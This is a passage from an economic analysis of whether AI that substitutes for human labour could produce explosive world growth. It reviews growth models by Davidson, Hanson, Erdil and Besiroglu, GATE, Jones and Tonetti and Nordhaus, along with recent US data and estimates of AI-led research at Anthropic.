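Yakovenko's fit to earlier centuries is more relevant to GWP. From 10,000 BCE to 1700, population follows a much slower curve that would not reach infinity until 3130. Around 1693 it switches to the fast hyperbola, and the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. His figures before 1800 come from HYDE, which relies heavily on the same guesses as other historical series, so the fit does not independently prove that a break occurred. But if he is right,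 the fast acceleration that forecasters extrapolate lasted three centuries, and much of it came from a new source of energy as well as from the number of people having ideas.

Official projections use births and deaths by age, and they put the peak much later. The UN's 2024 projection has population peaking in the mid-2080s, and the U.S. Census Bureau's has it peaking in 2092. Yakovenko notes that between 2017 and 2022 the UN moved its expected peak earlier, and he expects it to keep doing so. An earlier peak would strengthen the demographic adjustment. None of these projections shows a return to the old pattern, in which higher income meant larger families.

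### Growth with fewer people

In semi-endogenous models, slower population growth prevents acceleration and eventually lowers growth in income per person. Yet growth in income per person stayed almost unchanged during the long decline in American population growth, which looks like evidence against these models. Davidson answers that other changes offset this decline: more people went into research, education improved, women and people of colour gained access to better jobs, and more countries joined the technological frontier.

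John Fernald and Jones estimated the effects of some of these changes, attributing 58% of American growth in income per person since 1950 to the rising share of people in research and 20% to education. That leaves about a fifth of the roughly 2% annual growth, or 0.4 percentage points, for everything else. The steady-growth formula gives almost the same answer. With φA at −3 and population growth of 1%, output per person grows by 0.4% a year. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations assume that ideas become harder to find. Davidson considers the long period of steady income growth only weak evidence against these models. So many changes can offset slower population growth that it would take a long time to refute the models.

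The offsetting changes can't continue forever, since the share of people in research can't exceed 100%. In a 2017 projection that Davidson cites, Kruse-Andersen estimated that income per person would grow by an average of 0.45% a year up to 2100, without even allowing for slower population growth.

The Census Bureau's figures imply average population growth of about 0.4% a year until the peak. At that rate, the formula gives steady GWP growth of 1.2% a year if φA is −1.3 and 0.6% if it is −3. Actual growth could stay higher for decades while poorer countries catch up and the number of researchers keeps rising.

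Growth prospects are worse after population peaks. In a simple case, suppose researchers are a fixed share of the population, φ is −2.1, and technology is improving by 1% a year when population stops growing. Technology never stops improving, but its growth rate falls to 0.39% a year after 50 years and 0.24% after 100.

If population shrinks instead, technology approaches a ceiling. Jones found in 2020 that a permanently falling population can end growth in living standards. In the same simple case, technology would improve by only another 58% in total if population fell by 1% a year, and by another 89% if it fell by 0.5% a year. GWP would eventually shrink along with the number of people.

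These figures depend on φ staying at −2.1 and on the share of people in research staying fixed, and no one can know whether either will hold for the next century. Fertility could also recover. But without more people, or machines that can do their work, these models lead towards stagnation. A forecaster who moves the explosion later because of falling births, and then expects the old acceleration to resume by itself, therefore applies only part of the theory.

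## Adjusting for AI that substitutes for human labour

Extra output used to produce extra workers, who raised output further, until falling birth rates broke this feedback loop. Machines that can do people's work would restore it, since a richer economy can build more machines. Forecasters who had pushed back their predicted dates for explosive growth because of falling birth rates therefore moved them earlier again.

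### Machines as workers

Davidson starts from an extreme case in which Google announces robots that can do every human job for less than a person costs. Total labour is then the number of human workers plus the number of robots. Robots accumulate through investment, like any other machine, so labour is accumulable again and grows faster when output is higher.

In the previous section's example, with independent labour, growth accelerated only if the research-returns parameter φA was above −0.67. Once robots supply the labour, the cut-off returns to −9, so growth accelerates even at −3, Roodman's estimate for the United States. Robots would therefore restart the old acceleration whether falling births or harder research ended it, and a forecaster doesn't need to know which did.

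But restarting it does not bring an explosion this century, because at −3, growth starting from today's rate would still take at least two centuries to explode. An earlier explosion requires growth to jump when the robots arrive. The size of that jump depends on the cost of building them, and ancient output figures contain no information about that cost.

### Machines as capital

Replacing human labour with AI would change the effect of adding capital. If factories kept making and handing out laptops, output would rise at first, then stop because nobody would be left to use another one. An AI system could replace both the laptop and its user, so more machines would keep producing more output.

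In a Cobb-Douglas economy, automating a task moves its share of output from labour to capital. Let α be capital's share. Growth accelerates if

α + 1/(1 − φA) > 1

If φA is −3, the second term is 0.25, so capital's share must exceed 75% for the total to exceed 1. Capital's share is now about 40%, which makes the total 0.65, too low to meet the condition. In their 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu get a lower threshold of 68% from Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how much harder research has become.

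Below the threshold, growth settles at a steady rate. This table assumes that φA is −3, land has a tenth of output and population grows by 1% a year:

| Capital's share of output | Eventual growth of output per year |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 4.0% |
| 74% | 16% |
| Above 75% | Accelerates |

Raising capital's share from 40% to 60% means automating two-fifths of the work that people now do, but adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth. Nearly all the increase in growth occurs near the threshold. The model therefore predicts a long period of automation without much faster growth, so such a period would be poor evidence against a later explosion.

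### How easily capital replaces labour

Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at exactly 1. The CES formula, which Hanson used to join his growth modes, lets it vary:

F(K, L) = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is capital, L is labour and a sets the weight of capital. If σ is below 1, the amount of labour limits output however much capital there is. If σ is above 1, capital can replace every worker, although this may take a great deal of it. This condition is weaker than Davidson's assumption that robots replace people one for one.

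Production and research can have different elasticities, so there are three cases to compare. Output is technology A times F(K, L), and φ describes how the level of technology affects further discovery.

| σ above 1 in | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Production only | Output becomes proportional to A·K. Growth rises without limit as people improve technology, but never becomes infinite. |
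| Research only | Output stays proportional to A·L. Growth accelerates only if φ is above zero. |
| Both | Growth accelerates whatever φ is, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. |

The last row follows from the growth of capital and technology. Capital grows by s·A·K a year, where s is the share of output invested, and technology grows by A^φ·K. Dividing the first expression by the second shows that capital rises in proportion to A^(2−φ). Substituting this into the second expression gives a yearly gain in technology proportional to A², which is the hyperbolic equation again. When research is harder, each advance requires more capital, but the economy accumulates enough to supply it.

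Automating research alone has a small effect on long-run growth. If φ is −2.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, human researchers keep technology growing at about a third of the rate of population growth. Machine researchers raise that only to about half, because the number of people still limits the output that pays for the machines. Davidson replies that growth would surge temporarily while machines took over research, and that automated researchers might work out how to automate production too. He also notes that research on computer hardware and machine-learning software has much better returns, with φ at 0.8 or more, and these fields determine how cheaply the economy can build more AI.

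Existing data do not show an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. The forecast therefore assumes that AI will raise σ above that range, and the argument for this is based on AI's capabilities rather than on economic records.

### One task that stays human

A single elasticity does not capture the differences between jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models output as the result of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. The elasticity between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential. In Davidson's example of a cheese sandwich, machines make the bread and the cheese but a person must still put them together, so sandwich production grows only as fast as assembly.

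If one task can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at it. Automating every task removes this limit. Growth can also accelerate without ever reaching full automation, provided that machines keep improving and take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, such as half in the first year, two-thirds of the rest in the second, and three-quarters of what is left in the third.

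How much could output rise before the last human tasks stopped it? Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a share m of tasks. If the workers and machines that did those tasks stay idle, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − m))^(σ/(1−σ))

If they all move to the remaining tasks, the exponent rises to 1/(1 − σ).

| Share of tasks automated | σ between tasks | Rise in output if nothing moves | Rise in output if everything moves |
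|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 75% | 0.3 | 1.8-fold | 7.2-fold |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Both sides of the debate use this arithmetic. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the first row, without movement, and concludes that perfect automation of all cognitive work would raise output by only 18%. Erdil and Besiroglu use the last row, with movement, and get a hundredfold rise. At 30% growth a year, output takes almost 18 years to rise a hundredfold, so even the larger gain counts as explosive only if it arrives faster than that.

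Assuming infinite productivity also overstates the result. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. Automation on the scale shown in the table would need vastly more chips or much more efficient ones.

### Hanson's model of machine labour

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models machine workers using deliberately cautious assumptions. In its production function, labour has an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. These add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output, and growth can't accelerate through increasing returns. Technology improves by 1% a year and population grows by 1.5%, regardless of output. Computer prices halve every two years.

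While computers only assist people, output grows by 4.3% a year. Once computers can replace people, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, and growth rises to 45% a year, with output doubling every 18 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's review gives this growth rate as 40%, but the original has 45%. If people keep a fifth of labour's role, perhaps because customers like being served by a human, output doubles every 27 months, growing by about 31% a year.

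The result depends almost entirely on computers continuing to get cheaper. With a constant computer price, Hanson's growth formula gives 4.3% a year with full machine labour, the same as without it. Growth explodes in this model because machine workers keep getting cheaper, at a rate that Hanson took from past experience and extended indefinitely.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, reducing the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth became impossible. This sensitivity explains why he preferred the cautious version. It also means that small errors in a model with feedback can produce or remove an explosion.

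### What the historical curve adds

None of Hanson's inputs comes from the long-run series of gross world product (GWP). Erdil and Besiroglu go further and drop the falling computer prices too. They freeze technology and give labour 0.7 of output and capital 0.3. If s is the share of output that people invest, growth exceeds 30% a year as long as an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

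$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put the actual cost at about $15,000 by combining 2023 hardware prices with an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, investing 20% of output is enough, and Western countries have often invested that much.

The margin is smaller than it appears. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy would have to invest its entire output. If hardware prices halved every two and a half years, they would offset this in about eight years. The $15,000 figure also excludes robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention about $100,000 for an industrial robot, and if every AI worker needed one, the required investment share would rise to 83%.

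In models like this, explosive growth comes from accumulating capital alone. The models don't rely on output figures from before 1800, so a reader could accept them while distrusting all of those figures. Even if Roodman's curve is fully accepted, a separate argument is needed to show that AI can replace people at a low cost.

If AI substitutes for human labour but technology otherwise stays fixed, growth jumps to a higher rate and stays there. For growth to keep rising, technology must improve in response to rising output, and the long acceleration before 1900 is evidence that it once did. But we can't tell from the figures before 1500 whether growth rose smoothly, so they add only moderate support to models that don't rely on them.

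### Grading the arguments

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), first released in 2020, surveys such models. Erdil and Besiroglu made an early systematic assessment of the wider dispute. They set out three arguments for explosive growth (increasing returns, a fast-growing stock of AI workers, and a one-time surge from rapid automation) and nine against, and judged how likely each objection was to prevent it.

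They rated five objections "unlikely" to succeed: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that doesn't reliably do what people want, and statistics that miss the growth. They rated four "very unlikely": research getting harder, a preference for human workers, the modest effect of earlier technologies, and physical limits. Yet overall they judged explosive growth only about as likely as not, even if AI can do most or all work.

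These ratings are compatible, because only one objection has to succeed. If "unlikely" meant 15% and "very unlikely" 5%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of nine independent objections succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are related, which lowers that chance. For example, several depend on a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, so they would tend to fail together.

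In one case they explain how they reached a rating. They first estimated a 40% chance that scarce inputs would prevent explosive growth, based on how often new bottlenecks had appeared as growth accelerated in the past. They lowered this to "unlikely", partly because today's inputs have high enough returns to scale, and partly because AI workers could multiply quickly even if the objection were correct. The first reason is based on economies in which labour is the scarce input, so it is weak evidence about which input would be scarce after labour became abundant.

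### GATE

Researchers later tried to replace such judgments with simulated growth paths. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment in AI increases computing power, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do. This raises output, and people reinvest part of it in AI. The model assumes a planner who chooses investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. It treats AI as extra labour and holds technology outside AI constant.

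Building quickly costs extra. To add an amount I to a capital stock K, the economy must spend

I + a·I²/(2K)

where a is a number of years. If a were five, expanding the stock by 3% a year would cost 7.5% more than the basic price, and expanding it by 30% would cost 75% more.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, on the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% at around 50–70% automation. They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

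The default path has already diverged from reality. In it, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of GWP, whereas the largest commitment Potlogea and Ho mention is $500 billion. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the initial investment only to about 15% of GWP. The path also includes growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The UN forecasts 2.5% for 2026.

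Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including that the model is wrong in ways that investors can see, but they also take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That is possible, since a planner who counts every future benefit will invest more than a company that captures only some of them. But if we attribute low investment to investors and not to an error in the model, this comparison can't refute the model. Potlogea and Ho kept the obstacles optional because adding more of them could force the model towards a desired result, but leaving out known obstacles is also a choice, and it makes the model's predicted growth faster.

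Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges two other simplifications. The model assumes that AI can replace workers in every task without robots, although many tasks would need them, and this raises its growth estimates. It also leaves out advances in other technologies that would speed up growth, which lowers the estimates.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose model of births appeared in the previous section, and Christopher Tonetti project much slower growth. They call essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer does almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

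In Jones and Tonetti's model of the American economy, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Automation makes the economy richer, which funds more ideas. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two speeds of machine improvement. In the slower version, machines gain on people by 3.6% a year, their estimate for American private business since 1950. In the faster one, all machines gain by 9.5% a year, as in the computer industry.

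| Speed of machine improvement | Early growth in income per person | Later growth | Outcome if no task stays human |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in private business | 2.0% | 2.5% by 2075 | Explosion in the distant future |
| As in computers | 4.2% | About 10% by 2040 | Infinite income before 2060 |

On the slower path, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, the path is practically the same whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks stay human forever. So in this model, growth over the next few decades can't show whether an explosion is coming.

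The difference between the two versions comes down to one number, Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43·x)/3%

The 0.5% is how much people improve at their tasks each year, and x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Φ determines the outcome in a middle case, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes if Φ is above 1. With x at 4%, as in the computer version, Φ is about 2. The time-left formula for a hyperbola, with a scale exponent of Φ − 1 and initial growth of 4.2%, then gives a forecast of 23 years without using any ancient data. The full simulation takes about 40 years because weak links slow growth down.

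In the private-business version, x is 1.7% and Φ is just below 1, so growth in the middle case climbs very slowly towards 19% a year instead of exploding. If x were 1.75%, only 0.05 percentage points higher, Φ would reach 1, the threshold for an explosion in this case. In the other two cases, the outcome is the same whether or not Φ reaches 1. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, and it eventually falls to a low rate if 3% of tasks stay human.

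The two models differ mainly in how strongly weak links limit growth. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61, twice Jones and Tonetti's. GATE also ties automation to computing power, which can grow very fast, while Jones and Tonetti tie it to the past speed of machine improvement. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to different views of how severe the bottlenecks are. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that the fastest growth Jones considers is 13% by 2040, a figure apparently taken from a later version of the paper. It forecasts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner.

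Other estimates lie closer to the slow path. RAND estimated that annual growth would be 3.8 percentage points higher on average, and 2.6 at the median, if AI could completely replace people than if it only assisted them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario for 2030 that includes robots able to run autonomous factories. Under that scenario, the median economist expected American growth of only 3.5% a year up to 2050.

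### Measured and assumed inputs

The growth paths look equally precise, but their inputs have very different support:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of American output | 33–42% since 1950 | National accounts |
| Elasticity between capital and labour | 0.45–0.87 | Estimates from economies with little AI |
| Returns to research (φ) | About −2 | American data since 1930 |
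| Share of tasks that machines already do | 33% in 1950, 81% in 2023 | ChatGPT's answers |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 or 0.61 | Modellers' choice, guided by evidence |
| Yearly improvement of people at tasks | 0.5% | Assumption |
| Computing power needed to automate all work | Very uncertain | Assumption, guided by expert opinion |
| Share of tasks that will always stay human | 3%, or none | Assumption |

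Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". They asked it to list tasks that an industry has needed for decades, then to judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. The resulting speed of automation is the most important input to their economic model, and no official statistic could confirm it. Halving that speed reduces the yearly advantage of machines in private business from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

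The share of tasks that will always stay human is even harder to estimate, because no past data could measure it. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this by showing three possible futures. If a modeller uses only one, that choice largely determines whether growth explodes in the model.

### Objections and replies

**Essential human tasks.** Some tasks may resist automation because they are hard, and others because people want a person to do them, as with carers, priests and athletes. AI that needs human supervision would have the same effect. Davidson replies that firms could reorganise work to avoid tasks that machines can't do, and that a group with no preference for human workers could grow explosively on its own. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could rise eightfold even if a quarter of tasks stayed human and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were only one third. Growth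 would be explosive if that rise took less than eight years. Their calculation is sound on the size of the gain but doesn't establish its speed. A small share of human tasks can also rule out permanent acceleration without preventing a temporary period of explosive growth.

**Regulation.** Governments could limit large training runs, reserve work in courts and hospitals for people, or restrict the data that AI learns from. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the economic and military rewards of AI would make such rules hard to maintain, and that better algorithms would make AI cheaper to train and so harder to control. They give the example of England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out of the country between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the end of that period.

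The English case shows that people get around bans, but regulation could prevent explosive growth just by slowing automation. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's better answer is that growth would be uneven. When tasks are complements, automating the last few removes the last bottlenecks, so most of the gain comes near the end. This answer holds only if regulators eventually allow full automation.

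**Physical experiments.** A drug trial or a test of a new material takes time, however many AI researchers there are, so experiments could limit how fast research goes. Davidson lists them among the possible bottlenecks but gives only general replies, such as that the rewards for removing them would be huge. The objection is strong against hyperbolic growth, which requires technological progress to speed up. It is weaker against growth from accumulation, which reaches 30% even if technology stops improving. However, Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth would be much harder if AI couldn't speed up research, because the economy would have to make people richer using only existing products.

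Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people use about a thousandth as much energy as the earth receives from sunlight, and that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even if energy and land were used no more efficiently, which leaves room for well over a decade of explosive growth.

As with Roodman's curve, the speed of building may constrain growth more than any limit on the economy's eventual size. The best precedent is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate, without richer countries to copy as China had. AI could speed up building, but nobody has measured by how much.

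Limited demand could hold back growth from AI. People want only so much food, so as farming became more productive, food got cheaper, its share of spending fell, and further gains in farming added little to total growth. The same could happen to everything AI makes. Davidson replies that people adjust easily to getting 30% richer each year and want more. Erdil and Besiroglu add that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new products.

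Both replies show that people could use more output, but the effect on GWP depends on what they would buy. If they spent their new wealth mostly on human services, GWP growth would slow even while factories produced far more. Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on human workers for only 5–10% of today's tasks and would accept substitutes for the rest fairly easily, with an elasticity of 0.7. With those values, output could still rise more than a thousandfold. Erdil and Besiroglu chose them because they seemed realistic, but nobody has observed how people spend money in an economy where machines can do almost everything.

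## Measuring whether AI is replacing labour in the economy and in research

If capital begins to replace labour in the way that models of an AI-driven growth explosion require, some ordinary statistics should change well before growth does. The economist William Nordhaus listed these statistics before the current AI boom and checked them against American data.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, started from the production function

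Y = F(A·K, L)

where Y is output, L is labour, K is information capital such as computers and software, and A is the productivity of that capital. Writing g for a growth rate and α for capital's share of income, output grows at

g(Y) = α·[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)·g(L)

If the elasticity of substitution σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 as effective capital (A·K) outgrows labour. Growth then keeps rising, because it depends almost entirely on an input that the economy itself produces. If σ is below 1, α falls towards zero, and better computers eventually stop mattering.

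Nordhaus simulated this economy with a constant workforce, a σ of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth exploded after about 70 years. Wages were growing by 200% a year by year 80, although workers' share of total income fell towards zero. Falling wages are therefore not a sign of an approaching explosion in this model.

He derived six tests from the production side and one from consumer spending:

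| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching explosion | American data to about 2014 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
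| Capital's share of income | Rises | Rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose, especially intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rises | No broad rise | Negative |

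For the spending test, he compared price changes with spending changes in 89 categories of consumption from 1929 onwards. The shift away from the fastest-improving goods slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift towards those goods would have had limited meaning, since consumers who bought only computing would raise growth no higher than the rate at which computing improves.

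The last test addresses an objection from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss most of the gains from digital technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them would appear to get more output from the same inputs, but most of them showed no such increase.

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results to see when growth might pass 20% a year, his definition of the singularity. In his simulation this happened when capital's share passed 80%, which it would do around 2100 at the recent rate of increase. Information capital would take more than a century to reach that level.

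These straight-line projections fit poorly with a theory that predicts acceleration. With the simulation's settings, a capital share that starts at 40% of income rises by a little over half a percentage point in the first year, about as fast as it rose in the United States after 2000. The capital-share test alone would therefore have given much the same result in an economy about 70 years from an explosion. But those settings also imply that better capital adds 4 percentage points a year to growth (0.4 × 10%), whereas actual productivity growth from all causes was 1.0%. Something else therefore probably raised capital's share, and Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement error as possible causes.

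### Estimating how easily capital replaces labour

Nordhaus considered σ critical, and it is also the hardest of his statistics to measure. Economists usually infer it from how firms respond to prices. With the CES formula from the previous section, a firm that minimises its costs chooses

K/L = constant × (w/r)^σ

where w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, and firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5.

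σ is hard to estimate because technology changes at the same time as prices. Suppose capital per worker rises by 2% a year while capital's share of income stays level. This would happen if σ were 1, but also if σ were 0.5 and technology made workers 2% more productive each year, because capital per effective worker would then stay constant. A researcher has to assume how technology affects each input before calculating σ, and different assumptions give different answers.

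After reviewing earlier studies and newer data, Nordhaus concluded that σ for the whole economy cannot be reliably distinguished from 1. The range that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, 0.45 to 0.87, is entirely below 1. Nordhaus found that the elasticity of substitution between information capital and other inputs was above 1, though the elasticity for equipment may have been below 1 since 2000. These differences are small by the standards of economic statistics, but the estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value that separates an explosion from stagnation in Nordhaus's model.

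Old estimates may also be a poor guide to AI because they describe machines that needed people to run them. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none removes the need for pilots, and we can't infer the effect of the second change from data on the first. The estimates also average over all capital, most of which is buildings and ordinary equipment. An AI system that replaced workers perfectly would barely change the average while it remained a small part of total capital.

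One argument for expecting the old pattern to continue comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Nordhaus summarises. They model a race between automation and the invention of new tasks for people. By the time AI can do the jobs of 2016, the economy may need people for different ones. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared, but he calls this highly speculative. Past estimates of σ include the effects of this race only for technologies that automated tasks more slowly than new ones appeared.

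### The American economy in 2025 and 2026

Newer figures allow a partial repeat of Nordhaus's tests, and the clearest change is in investment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6% of GDP a year for 2025–32, a larger share than in the American canal, railway or electrification booms.

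Information capital is becoming more important, as Nordhaus's test requires. Computers, communications equipment and data centres now make up about 13% of private investment, on Furman's figures. But all other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and AI may have displaced some of it by pushing up interest rates. Explosive growth driven by capital accumulation requires total investment to rise.

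Furman estimated the effect on output with FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He compared the economy with and without data-centre spending above its 2015–22 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He estimated that this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, assuming that 75% of it went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. When he added the stock-market boom, which encourages people to spend more, the gain rose to 0.6%. Both figures are total gains since mid-2024.

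GWP includes the imported equipment, because some other country produced it, but all of this extra spending is still only about 0.4% of GWP. Furman's simulation also covers only the building of data centres and the rise in share prices, not the use of AI. Building empty warehouses on the same scale would also raise demand. He left out any productivity gains, though he sees "debatable and not large" signs of them.

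Productivity growth has risen, but the timing makes it unlikely that AI started the rise. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) puts growth in American output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022. The rise began before the release of ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small. Growth also remains below the nearly 3% a year of the 1995–2004 boom. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), likewise attributes the recent rise mostly to causes that came before generative AI.

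Comparing industries is a better way to isolate the effect of AI. Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared this with the share of firms using AI. Contributions rose more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. It was more than twice as strong without retail, whose contribution rose greatly although it used little AI. He warns against relying on that result, because dropping an inconvenient sector is risky when there are so few. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also found faster growth in industries that use more AI, but AI use explained little of the overall change.

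Some economists think the same statistics show AI raising productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that the productivity take-off became visible when the government cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 for a similar reason, after a large upward revision to the aggregate data. But the United States has about 160 million jobs, so if output is unchanged, 403,000 fewer jobs raise output per worker by only about 0.25%.

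Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock use a "productivity J-curve" to explain why gains might stay hidden. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training and reorganisation. National accounts count the cost of this work but not the lasting asset it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, the uncounted asset helps produce output, so measured productivity is too high. Syverson says the first phase can last well over a decade.

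The mechanism is plausible, but it makes a forecast of future gains hard to refute, because slow measured growth would neither confirm nor contradict the forecast. But if the accounts missed a tenth of output after ten years, they would have understated growth by only about one percentage point a year. An error of that size could hide an ordinary productivity boom, but not growth of 30% a year.

Business use is also at an early stage. According to Census Bureau survey data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives reported larger gains than were measured, and the gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. Firms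 that were replacing workers on a large scale would be expected to report gains mainly from cutting costs. Carollo and colleagues found some effects on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on overall employment.

Prices provide another check, since growth in Hanson's model of machine labour depended almost entirely on computers getting cheaper. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that AI demand has been pushing up prices over the past two years, including those of memory chips, and that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying more as a result. But Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year, so an AI worker can become cheaper even while some of its hardware becomes more expensive.

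### Automation inside AI research

Evidence of automation is much stronger inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how much of the company's research AI performs. It estimated that the company's Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

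According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

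The change in six months is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 26% level is less certain because Claude was rating its own maker's use of Claude. The figure also measures the share of tasks Claude leads, not its share of results. If people still lead the tasks that limit progress, Claude leading a quarter of the work could make little difference.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

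The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, notes that evidence of this kind depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

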